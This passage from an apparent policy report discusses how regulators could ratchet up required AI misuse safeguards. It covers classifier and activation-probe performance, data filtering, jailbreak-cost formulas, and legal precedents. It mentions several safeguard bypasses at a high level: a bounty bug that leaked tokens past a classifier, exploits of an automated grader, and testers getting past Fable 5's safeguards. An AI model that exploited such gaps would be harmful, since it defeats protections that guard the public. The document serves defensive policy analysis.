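Here $a_t$ is the list of the model's activations at that token, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the detector learns from labelled conversations, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm. During training, the detector's score is an average over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word does not trigger it.

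The detector needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed $a_t$ to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a detector on a mid-sized open model uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the detector passed about 5.5 percent of conversations to the second step.

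The table compares the practical 2025 version, the older two-classifier design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own tests, and the final 2026 version. An attack counts as serious if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Measure | Practical version, 2025 | Older design, rebuilt | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Under 5 percent of automated attacks succeeded | 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts | 1 serious attack in 198,000 attempts |
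| Traffic refused | 0.38 percent more than without classifiers | 0.073 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Extra computing | 23.7 percent | Set at 100 for comparison | 3.5 on the same scale |

In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent with the rebuilt older design to 0.05 percent. Anthropic presents the change as an 87 percent drop, measured from 0.38 percent.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious attacks on average. If testers find such attacks independently of each other, the chance of their finding one or none by luck is

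$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

A result with a 12 percent chance of being luck is encouraging but not decisive. The drop in computing use is much better established, because it is easy to measure and was more than 96 percent. The main achievement of the 2026 version was therefore to provide roughly the same protection, or somewhat better, with very little computing. This matters a great deal for a ratchet with a cost test, because a safeguard could fail the test one year and pass it the next without stopping any more attacks.

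Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent extra computing is for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. Almost all of that extra computing goes to the separate classifier in the second step, which needs about the same amount whatever model it protects. A model that takes a fifth as much computing to run would therefore need about 5 percent extra. Companies' claims that a good classifier is unaffordable may be most plausible for cheap models.

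### Google's detectors

Google DeepMind published its own work on activation detectors in the same month. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise requests for help with hacking. The best ones made about as many errors as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

They too combined the detector with a language model. The system allows requests that the detector scores very low, blocks those it scores very high, and leaves the uncertain ones, which were about 8 percent of the total, to the language model. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put detectors of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

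Two competitors arrived at nearly the same design for different kinds of misuse. This is good evidence that the idea works outside the company that first used it, although the Google team knew of Anthropic's work and cited it. A regulator could hardly accept the argument that activation detectors work only for Claude.

But the Google study also found that detectors can fail in conditions they were not trained for. Detectors trained on short requests did badly on long documents, partly because many of them average their scores over the whole text, so one harmful paragraph in a hundred pages barely changes the result. Kramár and colleagues fixed much of this by using the highest scores instead. Training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much.

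Google's detectors did little against attackers who adjust their requests until something works. They also read only what users send, not what the model answers. A developer can therefore have an activation detector and still be poorly protected. Six months after Google described its detectors, Gemini 3.1 Pro still did poorly in FAR.AI's tests. The detectors may not have been active in the version FAR.AI tested, and they covered only one of the five domains in the tests. Still, a rule that only required every developer to run an activation detector might have counted Gemini as compliant.

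### Removing dangerous training data

For downloadable models, whose users can switch classifiers off, the more relevant advance is training-data filtering.

The best public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. If it found at least two, a small classifier decided whether to remove the document. More than 90 percent of the documents had fewer than two and skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

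The researchers then trained the filtered models on the subject matter that had been removed, as someone who had downloaded the weights might do. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier protections for downloadable models had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

These results may not carry over to a leading model. The test models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest downloadable models now have nearly 3 trillion. The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined extra training with supplied documents.

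Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried something similar on a much larger model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. During that training, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

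Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 percent |
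| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7 percent |

The further training would have added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but this would not hinder an attacker much. If an attacker can use the model to try to exploit three flaws, and its chances of success on each are independent, the chance that at least one attack works is $1 - 0.19^3$, or 99.3 percent, compared with 99.9 percent without the removal.

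Some evidence supports counting this as a demonstrated safeguard. Moonshot compared versions of the model trained with and without the removal, which Maier notes is rare, and this is better evidence than most developers offer for their training methods. DeepSeek's score also suggests that the removal was enough to put a model with stronger general abilities slightly behind a rival at hacking.

But the evidence has two large gaps. Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Its published results also do not show how quickly extra training would restore the missing skill, which is the main question for a downloadable model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, but Moonshot's removal affected only the later stages of training, so the model may have kept much of what it had already learned about security.

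The model's other protections do not make up for this. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) shows that the model's refusals are easy to get around. Kimi K3 was no better in this respect. British and American government testers reported through NIST, the US standards agency, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

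The removal is a demonstrated method with a small effect. A regulator could reasonably use it to ask other developers for the same comparison, but it would be a poor basis for a requirement, because people can misuse a model for hacking if it still solves 81 percent of these tasks.

Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It did not want a downloadable model to go beyond the hacking abilities of AI that was already available, and says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Unlike a safeguard ratchet, which requires more protection as competitors' safeguards improve, this principle permits more dangerous releases as competitors' models become more capable. It also does not account for the classifiers and account bans that limit attackers' use of the closed models. Moonshot argues, fairly, that open access also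 helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

### From a published result to a legal duty

The process would start with a demonstration on one fixed version of a product, using that version for all the figures on strength, wrongful refusals and cost. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme showed why the regulator should test the whole product. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier. Many of the highest scores also came from exploiting the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right things.

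Independent testers then need to repeat the result. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI have all attacked versions of Anthropic's system, which helps to establish that it works for Anthropic. A duty on everyone also depends on whether another developer could build an equally good one. Sharma and colleagues left out some details to keep their system secure, so a competitor can't just follow the paper. Competitors also have little incentive to try, since a company that fails to reproduce a rival's safeguard may avoid a new duty. The regulator could instead pay a university or a testing company to build the safeguard on a downloadable model and publish how well it worked.

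A test of how much a safeguard burdens users should look beyond the average refusal rate. Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, but those refusals probably fall mainly on people with legitimate technical questions. If 1 percent of all requests were about chemistry or biology, and every refusal fell on them, the system would refuse one in twenty of those. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry. A regulator should therefore set a separate limit on refusals for a sample of real questions from scientists. It also has to check how many refusals are wrongful, because some will have been justified.

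The safeguard also has to work on other models and products. Each model has its own activations, so another developer cannot copy Anthropic's detector and has to train its own. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data gave better protection, so a small company that uses the same method with a smaller classifier or less data may get a weaker result. A classifier that works in a chat window may not work on an agent that reads long files and runs code, as Google's trouble with long documents suggests. If a safeguard works only in chat, the duty should cover only chat until someone shows that it works elsewhere.

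Next, the regulator has to choose whether to require the method itself or only the performance it achieves. A rule from early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for requests and answers, a design that Anthropic replaced with a cheaper one within a year. Under a performance rule, such as a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak, developers could have switched to the cheaper design as soon as it was ready. EPA's water limits are also performance rules.

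It would be better to base a rule for downloadable models on what the model can do after testers have spent a fixed budget retraining it than to require a particular training method. O'Brien and colleagues ran essentially this test. No test can cover everything that people might do to the weights, but a developer can use a required method and still release a dangerous model. Moonshot would probably pass a rule that said "remove hacking material from the later stages of training", and its model can still hack.

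The last decision is the compliance date, which should depend on the type of safeguard. A developer can add a classifier to a model that is already on sale, so a deadline of several months may be realistic. Data filtering cannot remove text that a model has already learned, so a filtering duty would have to apply to models whose training starts after a certain date. It could then be a year or more before most users had a filtered model.

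Suppose a regulator had allowed at most 5 percent extra computing. The classifiers of January 2025 would have exceeded that limit, but those of January 2026 would have met it. With six months for outside tests and another six to comply, the duty would have begun in January 2027, two years after the first paper. That is fast compared with water pollution rules, but attackers may have found a way around the design by then.

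### Five invented developers

The choice of formula can matter more than any of these steps. Suppose an industry has five developers, outside testers measured all five in the same month, and there is no earlier requirement to preserve.

| Developer | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 0.01 percent | 0 percent |
| B | $2,000 | 0.03 percent | 1 percent |
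| C | $10,000 | 0.05 percent | 1 percent |
| D | $20,000 | 0.10 percent | 3 percent |
| E | $100,000 | 0.40 percent | 24 percent |

The cost test excludes any safeguard that refuses more than 0.2 percent of harmless requests or adds more than 5 percent to computing. Developer E, whose refusals and overhead resemble those of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, fails on both counts. The three formulas then give these requirements:

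| Formula | Without the cost test | With the cost test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Average of the best five | $26,500 | $8,125 (only four developers are left) |
| Median | $10,000 | $6,000 |

Without the cost test, the average is

$$\frac{500 + 2{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 20{,}000 + 100{,}000}{5} = 26{,}500 \text{ dollars.}$$

With the test, E drops out and the other four average $8,125. Their median is $6,000, halfway between B and C.

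In industries with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act sets its floor at the average of the best five. This example has only five developers, so the formula would average all of them, including the one with the worst safeguards. It would exclude a developer only if a sixth appeared. The real frontier AI industry is about this small. FAR.AI's leaderboard has four companies, one fewer than the formula requires.

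The average also depends heavily on one company. E accounts for $20,000 of the $26,500, and four of the five developers fall short of the result. If A made its model four times as hard to jailbreak, the average would rise by only $300. If E doubled its own score, the average would rise by $20,000. A regulator could reduce this effect with a geometric mean, which multiplies the five costs and takes the fifth root:

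$$\sqrt[5]{500 \times 2{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 100{,}000} \approx 7{,}200 \text{ dollars.}$$

This gives a doubling by A the same weight as a doubling by E, which makes more sense when costs range from hundreds of dollars to a hundred thousand.

The formula matters to the public because attackers can go to the weakest model. That is now A's, which costs $500 to jailbreak. Once every developer complies, jailbreaking any model will cost at least the required amount. Under the cost test, requiring developers to match the best would make misuse 40 times as expensive, while requiring them to match the median would make it 12 times as expensive. C and D would not have to do anything under the median requirement.

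The limits in the cost test matter just as much. If the regulator allowed only 2 percent extra computing, D would fail as well, and the requirement under "match the best" would fall from $20,000 to C's $10,000. The result also depends on whether the regulator tests one setting of each safeguard or several. E might have a lighter setting that costs attackers $40,000, refuses 0.1 percent of harmless requests and adds 4 percent to computing. That setting would pass the test and raise the requirement from $20,000 to $40,000, but a regulator that tested only the setting E sells would miss it.

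A year later, E replaces most of its expensive screening with an activation detector. Jailbreaking its model still costs $100,000, but the safeguard now refuses only 0.05 percent of harmless requests and adds 1 percent to the computing needed. E now passes the cost test, so the requirement under "match the best" rises from $20,000 to $100,000, although no model has become harder to jailbreak. D, which set the standard the year before, now has to make its safeguards five times as strong. Under the median, the requirement would rise only from $6,000 to $10,000, and D would already comply.

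## Who decides which safeguard is the best?

The regulator in the last example had test results for all five developers and knew how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. A real law has to specify who runs those tests and who sets that limit. No existing body has the expertise, access, independence and legal power to do both. It would probably work best for a government institute and outside testers to measure the safeguards, a regulator to set the requirement, and courts to correct it if it is arbitrary or plainly too low.

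### Three levels in German law

German lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades, because many of their country's safety laws refer to the current state of technology instead of listing requirements. The leading decision is the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). A man who owned a farm within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor sued to have its licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament had to write more concrete criteria for such a dangerous plant.

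The Constitutional Court upheld the Act and described three phrases that lawmakers can use to keep a standard up to date. If a law refers to generally accepted technical rules, officials only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the standard will lag behind the technology. If it refers to the state of the art, a method can count before engineers generally accept it, but the facts will be harder for officials and judges to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to existing scientific knowledge.

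In 2005, the German gas and water trade magazine *energie | wasser-praxis* explained how these levels work in practice. The table is based on its article *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben*.

| Level | Whose opinion counts | How cost counts | Who usually writes the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules | Most practitioners, users, consumers and authorities | Rule-writers take it into account | Private standards bodies |
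| State of the art | Leading experts | It can come second, depending on the law | Public committees or authorities |
| State of science and technology | Leading scientists and engineers, using the newest defensible findings | It is no excuse for leaving a danger in place | Public committees or authorities |

A law's wording can therefore decide who defines the duty. If an AI law required generally accepted safeguards, the regulator would ask engineers across the industry what they use, and they might well say that they screen text. If the law required state-of-the-art safeguards, the regulator would ask the leading specialists, who would probably name activation detectors. At the highest level, the law might require a training method that had worked only on small research models, if the experts thought it necessary.

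The phrase "state of the art" can also mean different things in different laws. The European Code of Practice defines it as the forefront of research, which is closer to the highest German level than to the middle one.

The Constitutional Court accepted vague wording because it thought fixed rules would make people less safe as technology changed. It also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. But it acknowledged that vague wording leaves officials and courts to decide what the law requires. If nobody in government has the expertise, the companies will largely make those decisions.

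German statutes can reduce the uncertainty by naming a set of technical rules and presuming that anyone who follows them complies. A company may use another method, but it has to prove that this method is generally accepted too. An AI law could treat a published package of safeguards the same way, and let a developer with an unusual design qualify through tests instead. The presumption would have to end quickly if someone found a jailbreak that defeated the package.

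### The candidates

At least six kinds of body could judge AI safeguards. The ratings in the table are rough, and a well-written law could improve several of them.

| Possible judge | Expertise | Access to unpublished safeguards | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Has to recruit it | Can demand it, if the law allows | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Slow if every change needs a new regulation |
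| Government institute | Strong | Often depends on goodwill | Fairly good, but it needs companies' cooperation | Fast at testing, with no power to act |
| Independent tester | Strong in its speciality | Varies by developer | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Fast |
| Industry body | Very strong | Members can share what they like | Weak | Fast if members agree |
| Standards organisation | Comes from its committee members | Little | Depends on the balance of the committee | Usually slow |
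| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Can order disclosure in a lawsuit | Strong | Years after the harm |

The UK AI Security Institute may be the best-qualified tester. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with recruiting excellent technical staff on government salaries. It can also draw on national security expertise that a private tester would struggle to match. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

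*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reaches a similar view. It warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants the Government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable and which safeguards the risks require. Even with new powers, Britain would have trouble enforcing such decisions because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

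The institute does not want to decide which safeguard is best either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), it wrote that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Besides recording what companies already do, it intends to identify practices that they urgently need and do not yet have. Germany's public committee on workplace equipment has a comparable job, which includes developing rules that are not yet common in the trade, but German employers have to take the committee's rules into account.

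Independent testers have a different access problem. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers examine, and that companies don't have to act on the results. SecureBio does such testing and would benefit from a law requiring it, but the concern about scope is credible because a company that chooses which product to submit can leave out its weakest.

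ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist, so the government has to do the checking at first. It could hand some of the work to approved firms later. A 2026 Virginia law orders only a study of whether a voluntary version is feasible. In that version, expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval.

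The main argument for letting an industry body decide is that companies know the most about their own safeguards. The best-known such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its report on testing for dangerous abilities, presents a snapshot of emerging practices across the industry. Such a snapshot could help a regulator identify best practice. It is less useful for finding the state of the art, because what most members do may be well behind what one of them has achieved.

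A stronger industry body may follow. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The authority has power because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises its rules. An AI body without similar backing could expel a member but not stop it from selling a model.

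So far, the US government has favoured voluntary arrangements. In October the White House and several leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation and considers it a positive step in many ways. The commitment would be a weak basis for a ratchet, because the developer with the poorest safeguards could decline to take part.

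Standards organisations bring more people into the process, but agreement takes time. For example, Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union and six other members set up a network of government AI institutes in 2024. They completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance covers how to evaluate AI, and agreeing on how strong safeguards must be would probably take longer.

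A regulator has the clearest legal authority. It can demand access, punish a company that refuses, and answer to elected politicians. But regulators can be understaffed and slow. The EU's AI Office is small, and EPA has water limits that are decades old. ARI's proposed regulator would rely on CAISI for technical analysis, which is a sensible way to get expertise without building a second laboratory.

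### What the courts can add

Courts can hold a company to a higher standard than its industry follows, even if no regulator has acted. The classic American example is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In a 1928 gale off New Jersey, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to seek shelter, but the only receivers on board belonged to crew members and did not work. The tugs' owner could point out that most owners on the coast did not supply radios, since only one line did.

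The court held the owner liable anyway. An adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. American courts still quote the decision. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an index of later citations, includes a case from 2000 about a trucker's duty to follow temperature instructions for cargo.

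Activation detectors would fit this reasoning fairly well. They take little compute to run on a large model, and both Anthropic and Google have built them. A developer that didn't use them could not defend itself just by showing that most companies didn't use them either. Reliability is harder to judge than it was for radios, because a detector that worked when the developer released the model may have stopped working against newer attacks by the time the harm occurred.

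American product-liability law offers a similar route. In many states, someone who sues over a dangerous design has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. If a court treated an AI model as a product, a competitor's classifier would be an obvious example of such an alternative. The developer would answer that the classifier cost too much, blocked too many honest users or would not have stopped this attacker. A ratchet's cost test and independent trials are meant to settle these questions in advance, so a regulator's published results would be valuable evidence in such a lawsuit.

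Courts cannot run a ratchet on their own. The *Hooper* decision came four years after the storm, and AI developers would replace their models several times in that period. A lawsuit also requires that someone has already been harmed, which is too late to learn that safeguards against biological weapons were too weak.

German judges are more cautious than Hand about deciding technical questions themselves. In a 1985 case about a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court said that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a statement of claim about another nuclear plant, quotes a later ruling that relies on this principle. For AI, judges could combine the two approaches, deferring to a regulator that has examined the evidence and deciding for themselves when none has.

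### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government decided that two AI models could not stay on the market in their existing form, although it had published no standard for their safeguards. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 under tighter controls because it was more useful for finding and exploiting software flaws.

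On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It reportedly gave the company 90 minutes, according to SecureBio. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government cited national security but gave the company no specifics.

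Doubts about the safeguards seem to have been an important reason for the order. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* instead traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The accounts differ on who found the weakness, but in both, a bypass had been demonstrated before the order.

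The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had added safeguards by then, and The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a warning that these would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users got the models back on 1 July, though the department kept the right to restrict them again.

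ARI says that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the episode a de facto licensing scheme. ARI was itself campaigning for a licensing-style law, but the description fits Anthropic's case, because the company could not offer its models normally until officials were satisfied, and it had no published test to pass. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reports that the government was still negotiating voluntary release standards with developers on 2 July.

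The government may have been right about the danger. A model that is very good at hacking needs strong safeguards, and officials who learn of a serious bypass cannot wait two years for a committee. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but it probably tested the model with the added safeguards, so its result is weak evidence about the version that worried the government.

Nobody outside the talks can tell how much protection was enough, or whether officials would require the same of a competitor, so other developers learned very little about what to build. A ratchet would have given the officials a basis for comparison, such as how well other models resisted the same attacks. They might still have required stronger safeguards for a model as capable as Fable 5, but they could have specified how much stronger.

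The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic argued that Fable 5, with its restrictions, gave attackers no unique advantage, SecurityBrief US reports. The company also said the industry had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. It has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The measure would score, among other things, how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how wide a range of tasks it works on.

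### A common way to measure

The most developed plan for comparing safeguards covers biological misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Under these, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and the share of harmless requests their safeguards wrongly refuse. They would also report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and what the model does after a bypass.

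Each major version of a product would get its own results, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Developers would explain how they reassess their safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. Vetted scientists could get fuller access, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions.

Under these recommendations, a developer's safeguards have to get stronger as its model becomes more useful for biological misuse, regardless of what its competitors have achieved. The recommendations are therefore not a ratchet, but they would produce most of the data that a ratchet needs. In the earlier notation, they supply the scores $A_t$ but leave open the choice of the statistic $Q$.

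The report proposes combining the results into overall "safeguard levels", which turns measurement into policy. Suppose testers compare two safeguards on a million harmless biology requests and 1,000 harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers given | Honest requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 percent | 2 percent | 10 | 20,000 |
| Y | 97 percent | 0.1 percent | 30 | 1,000 |

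X prevents 20 more harmful answers than Y but wrongly refuses 19,000 more requests, or 950 for each additional harmful answer prevented. Whether X is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is and what honest users lose. X is probably better if the answers could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if they are about food poisoning. The Kalkar court applied a similar principle to reactors, holding that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious.

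Testers can measure the four percentages in the table, but they have no special authority to decide that one prevented answer is worth 950 refusals. An accountable regulator should set that ratio, or at least the maximum refusal rate, and publish it before the tests. Otherwise, whoever designs the overall score will make the decision without anyone noticing.

The GovAI report also points out that current evaluations concentrate on the model and mostly leave out account checks and monitoring after release. A developer that bans attackers within an hour could therefore seem to have weaker safeguards than it does. The report outlines what it calls a preliminary framework for testing these parts as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety in general as relatively immature.

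### Secret safeguards

Developers have good reason to hide how their safeguards work, because attackers could use the details to find gaps and competitors could copy years of expensive work. But a judge that never sees the strongest safeguards will set the standard too low.

A performance rule avoids much of this conflict, because the regulator can measure how strong a safeguard is and how often it wrongly refuses requests without publishing the design. According to the German magazine, technical rules with legal force should be public and easy to obtain. An AI regulator could meet this requirement by publishing the required score and the testing method while keeping the classifiers and the exact test questions confidential.

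Secrecy also gives limited protection against attackers, who can probe any model on sale. FAR.AI's researchers got past the safeguards on Gemini and Grok by combining known techniques. Hiding a classifier's training data probably slows attackers down, but a safeguard that works only while its design is secret will fail once someone leaks or guesses the design. Working jailbreaks are more sensitive than safeguard designs, so a tester should give them to the developer and publish only the score until there is a fix.

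Trade secrets are a stronger argument against letting an industry body judge safeguards, because the examiners would work for the company's rivals. Amazon's part in the June events is an awkward example, since Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and a developer of its own models. There is no sign that this affected its researchers' work, and competitors may be very good at finding flaws. But a company will show more to a government tester with a legal duty of confidentiality than to a competitor.

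Outsiders cannot check confidential results, but the regulator could have a second team test each of the strongest safeguards. The regulator could also pay someone to build a public version on a downloadable model. Without one to study, small developers would learn what score to reach but not how to reach it.

### Different models and products

A developer may object that its model is too different from the leader's for a fair comparison. SecureBio's answer is to standardise the tests. If evaluators run the same test with the same settings, they can compare scores across models and over time. This works reasonably well for a fixed set of questions but less well for expert attackers, who improve with practice and may know one company's products better than another's. The regulator should therefore rotate the attackers among the models.

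GovAI's recommendation to report each version separately is a good way to handle differences between products. Suppose a model withstands attack for 30 hours in the company's app, for 6 hours through a service for software developers, and for 1 hour in a version for vetted biologists. An attacker who cannot pass the vetting will use the 6-hour version, so the regulator should compare it with competitors' public products. The useful test for the biologists' version is how easily an impostor can get an account.

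Some differences between products justify different duties. A model that only answers questions does not need a safeguard against tool misuse. But the developer should have to show why the difference matters, because every product is unusual in some way.

### Standards that favour their authors

The companies drafting the jailbreak severity scale will have jailbreaks of their own models scored on it. They have the best data and probably want a workable scale, since Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales for lack of one. But small choices in the scale's design could favour them. A developer that relies on classifiers would benefit from a scale based only on the model's answers, while one that relies on banning accounts would want credit for quick bans. All of them would benefit if the scale didn't count help that attackers could already get from a competitor's model.

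ARI thinks companies should advise on the rules but that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write them. It says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Large companies might also write rules that are too demanding for others, for example by requiring a method that needs millions of real conversations to train. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is another developer's plan for common measurements, and any company that offers to write the measuring rules deserves the same scrutiny.

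Requiring results instead of methods removes the most obvious form of favouritism. The regulator can also score the same tests in several ways, as FAR.AI did with its cost estimates. If the choice of scale changes which developer ranks first, the regulator should have to explain that choice publicly.

Government control does not fully solve the problem either. CAISI belongs to the same Commerce Department that restricted Anthropic's models, and Lutnick said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A department with that aim could be too lenient with American companies, or harsher with those it dislikes. Germany's public committees include scientists, insurers, inspectors and industry, but critics complain that outsiders have almost no formal chance to object to a draft. Private standards bodies give outsiders a better chance, according to the magazine, but the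 magazine belongs to the gas and water association that writes many of those private rules.

Under German law, experts draft a technical rule, but it gains legal weight only after a public authority publishes it. This compromise would suit AI. The companies' severity scale could be the draft. The UK institute and CAISI could test it on past jailbreaks whose consequences they already understand, outsiders could object to its weights, and the regulator could then adopt, change or reject the scale.

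## Would a ratchet punish the developer with the best safeguards?

A ratchet could punish the developer with the best safeguards, but less than many people would expect. If any improvement a developer demonstrates this year will become a legal duty next year, the developer may hide improvements, delay them, or never look for them. Economists have studied this problem mainly in planned economies, where factories held back output to keep their future targets low. Each factory's target was based on its own past output, whereas a ratchet for AI safeguards would set one requirement for the whole industry. The developer with the best safeguards would already meet that requirement, while its competitors would have to pay to catch up, so the leader may even gain. It can still lose in several ways, some of which lawmakers can prevent.

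### Why good performers hold back

In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) writes that nearly all economic planning uses current performance to set future targets. A manager who does better this year earns more now but faces a harder target later.

A hypothetical tractor factory shows the effect over two years. The factory can make 140 tractors a year, but the planning ministry knows only that it has made 100 a year. The ministry pays the manager $1,000 for each tractor above the target and dismisses the manager if the factory misses it. Each tractor above 100 takes extra effort that the manager values at $400. This year's target is 100, and next year's will be whatever the factory makes this year.

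| Manager's plan | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 140 tractors in both years | $24,000 | −$16,000 (the target is now 140, so there is no bonus for the extra effort) | $8,000 |
| Make 100, then 140 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The manager earns three times as much by hiding the factory's ability for a year, and the country loses 40 tractors. The ministry could avoid this by promising to keep the target at 100 for both years. But once it has seen 140 tractors, it has an obvious reason to break the promise, and the manager knows this.

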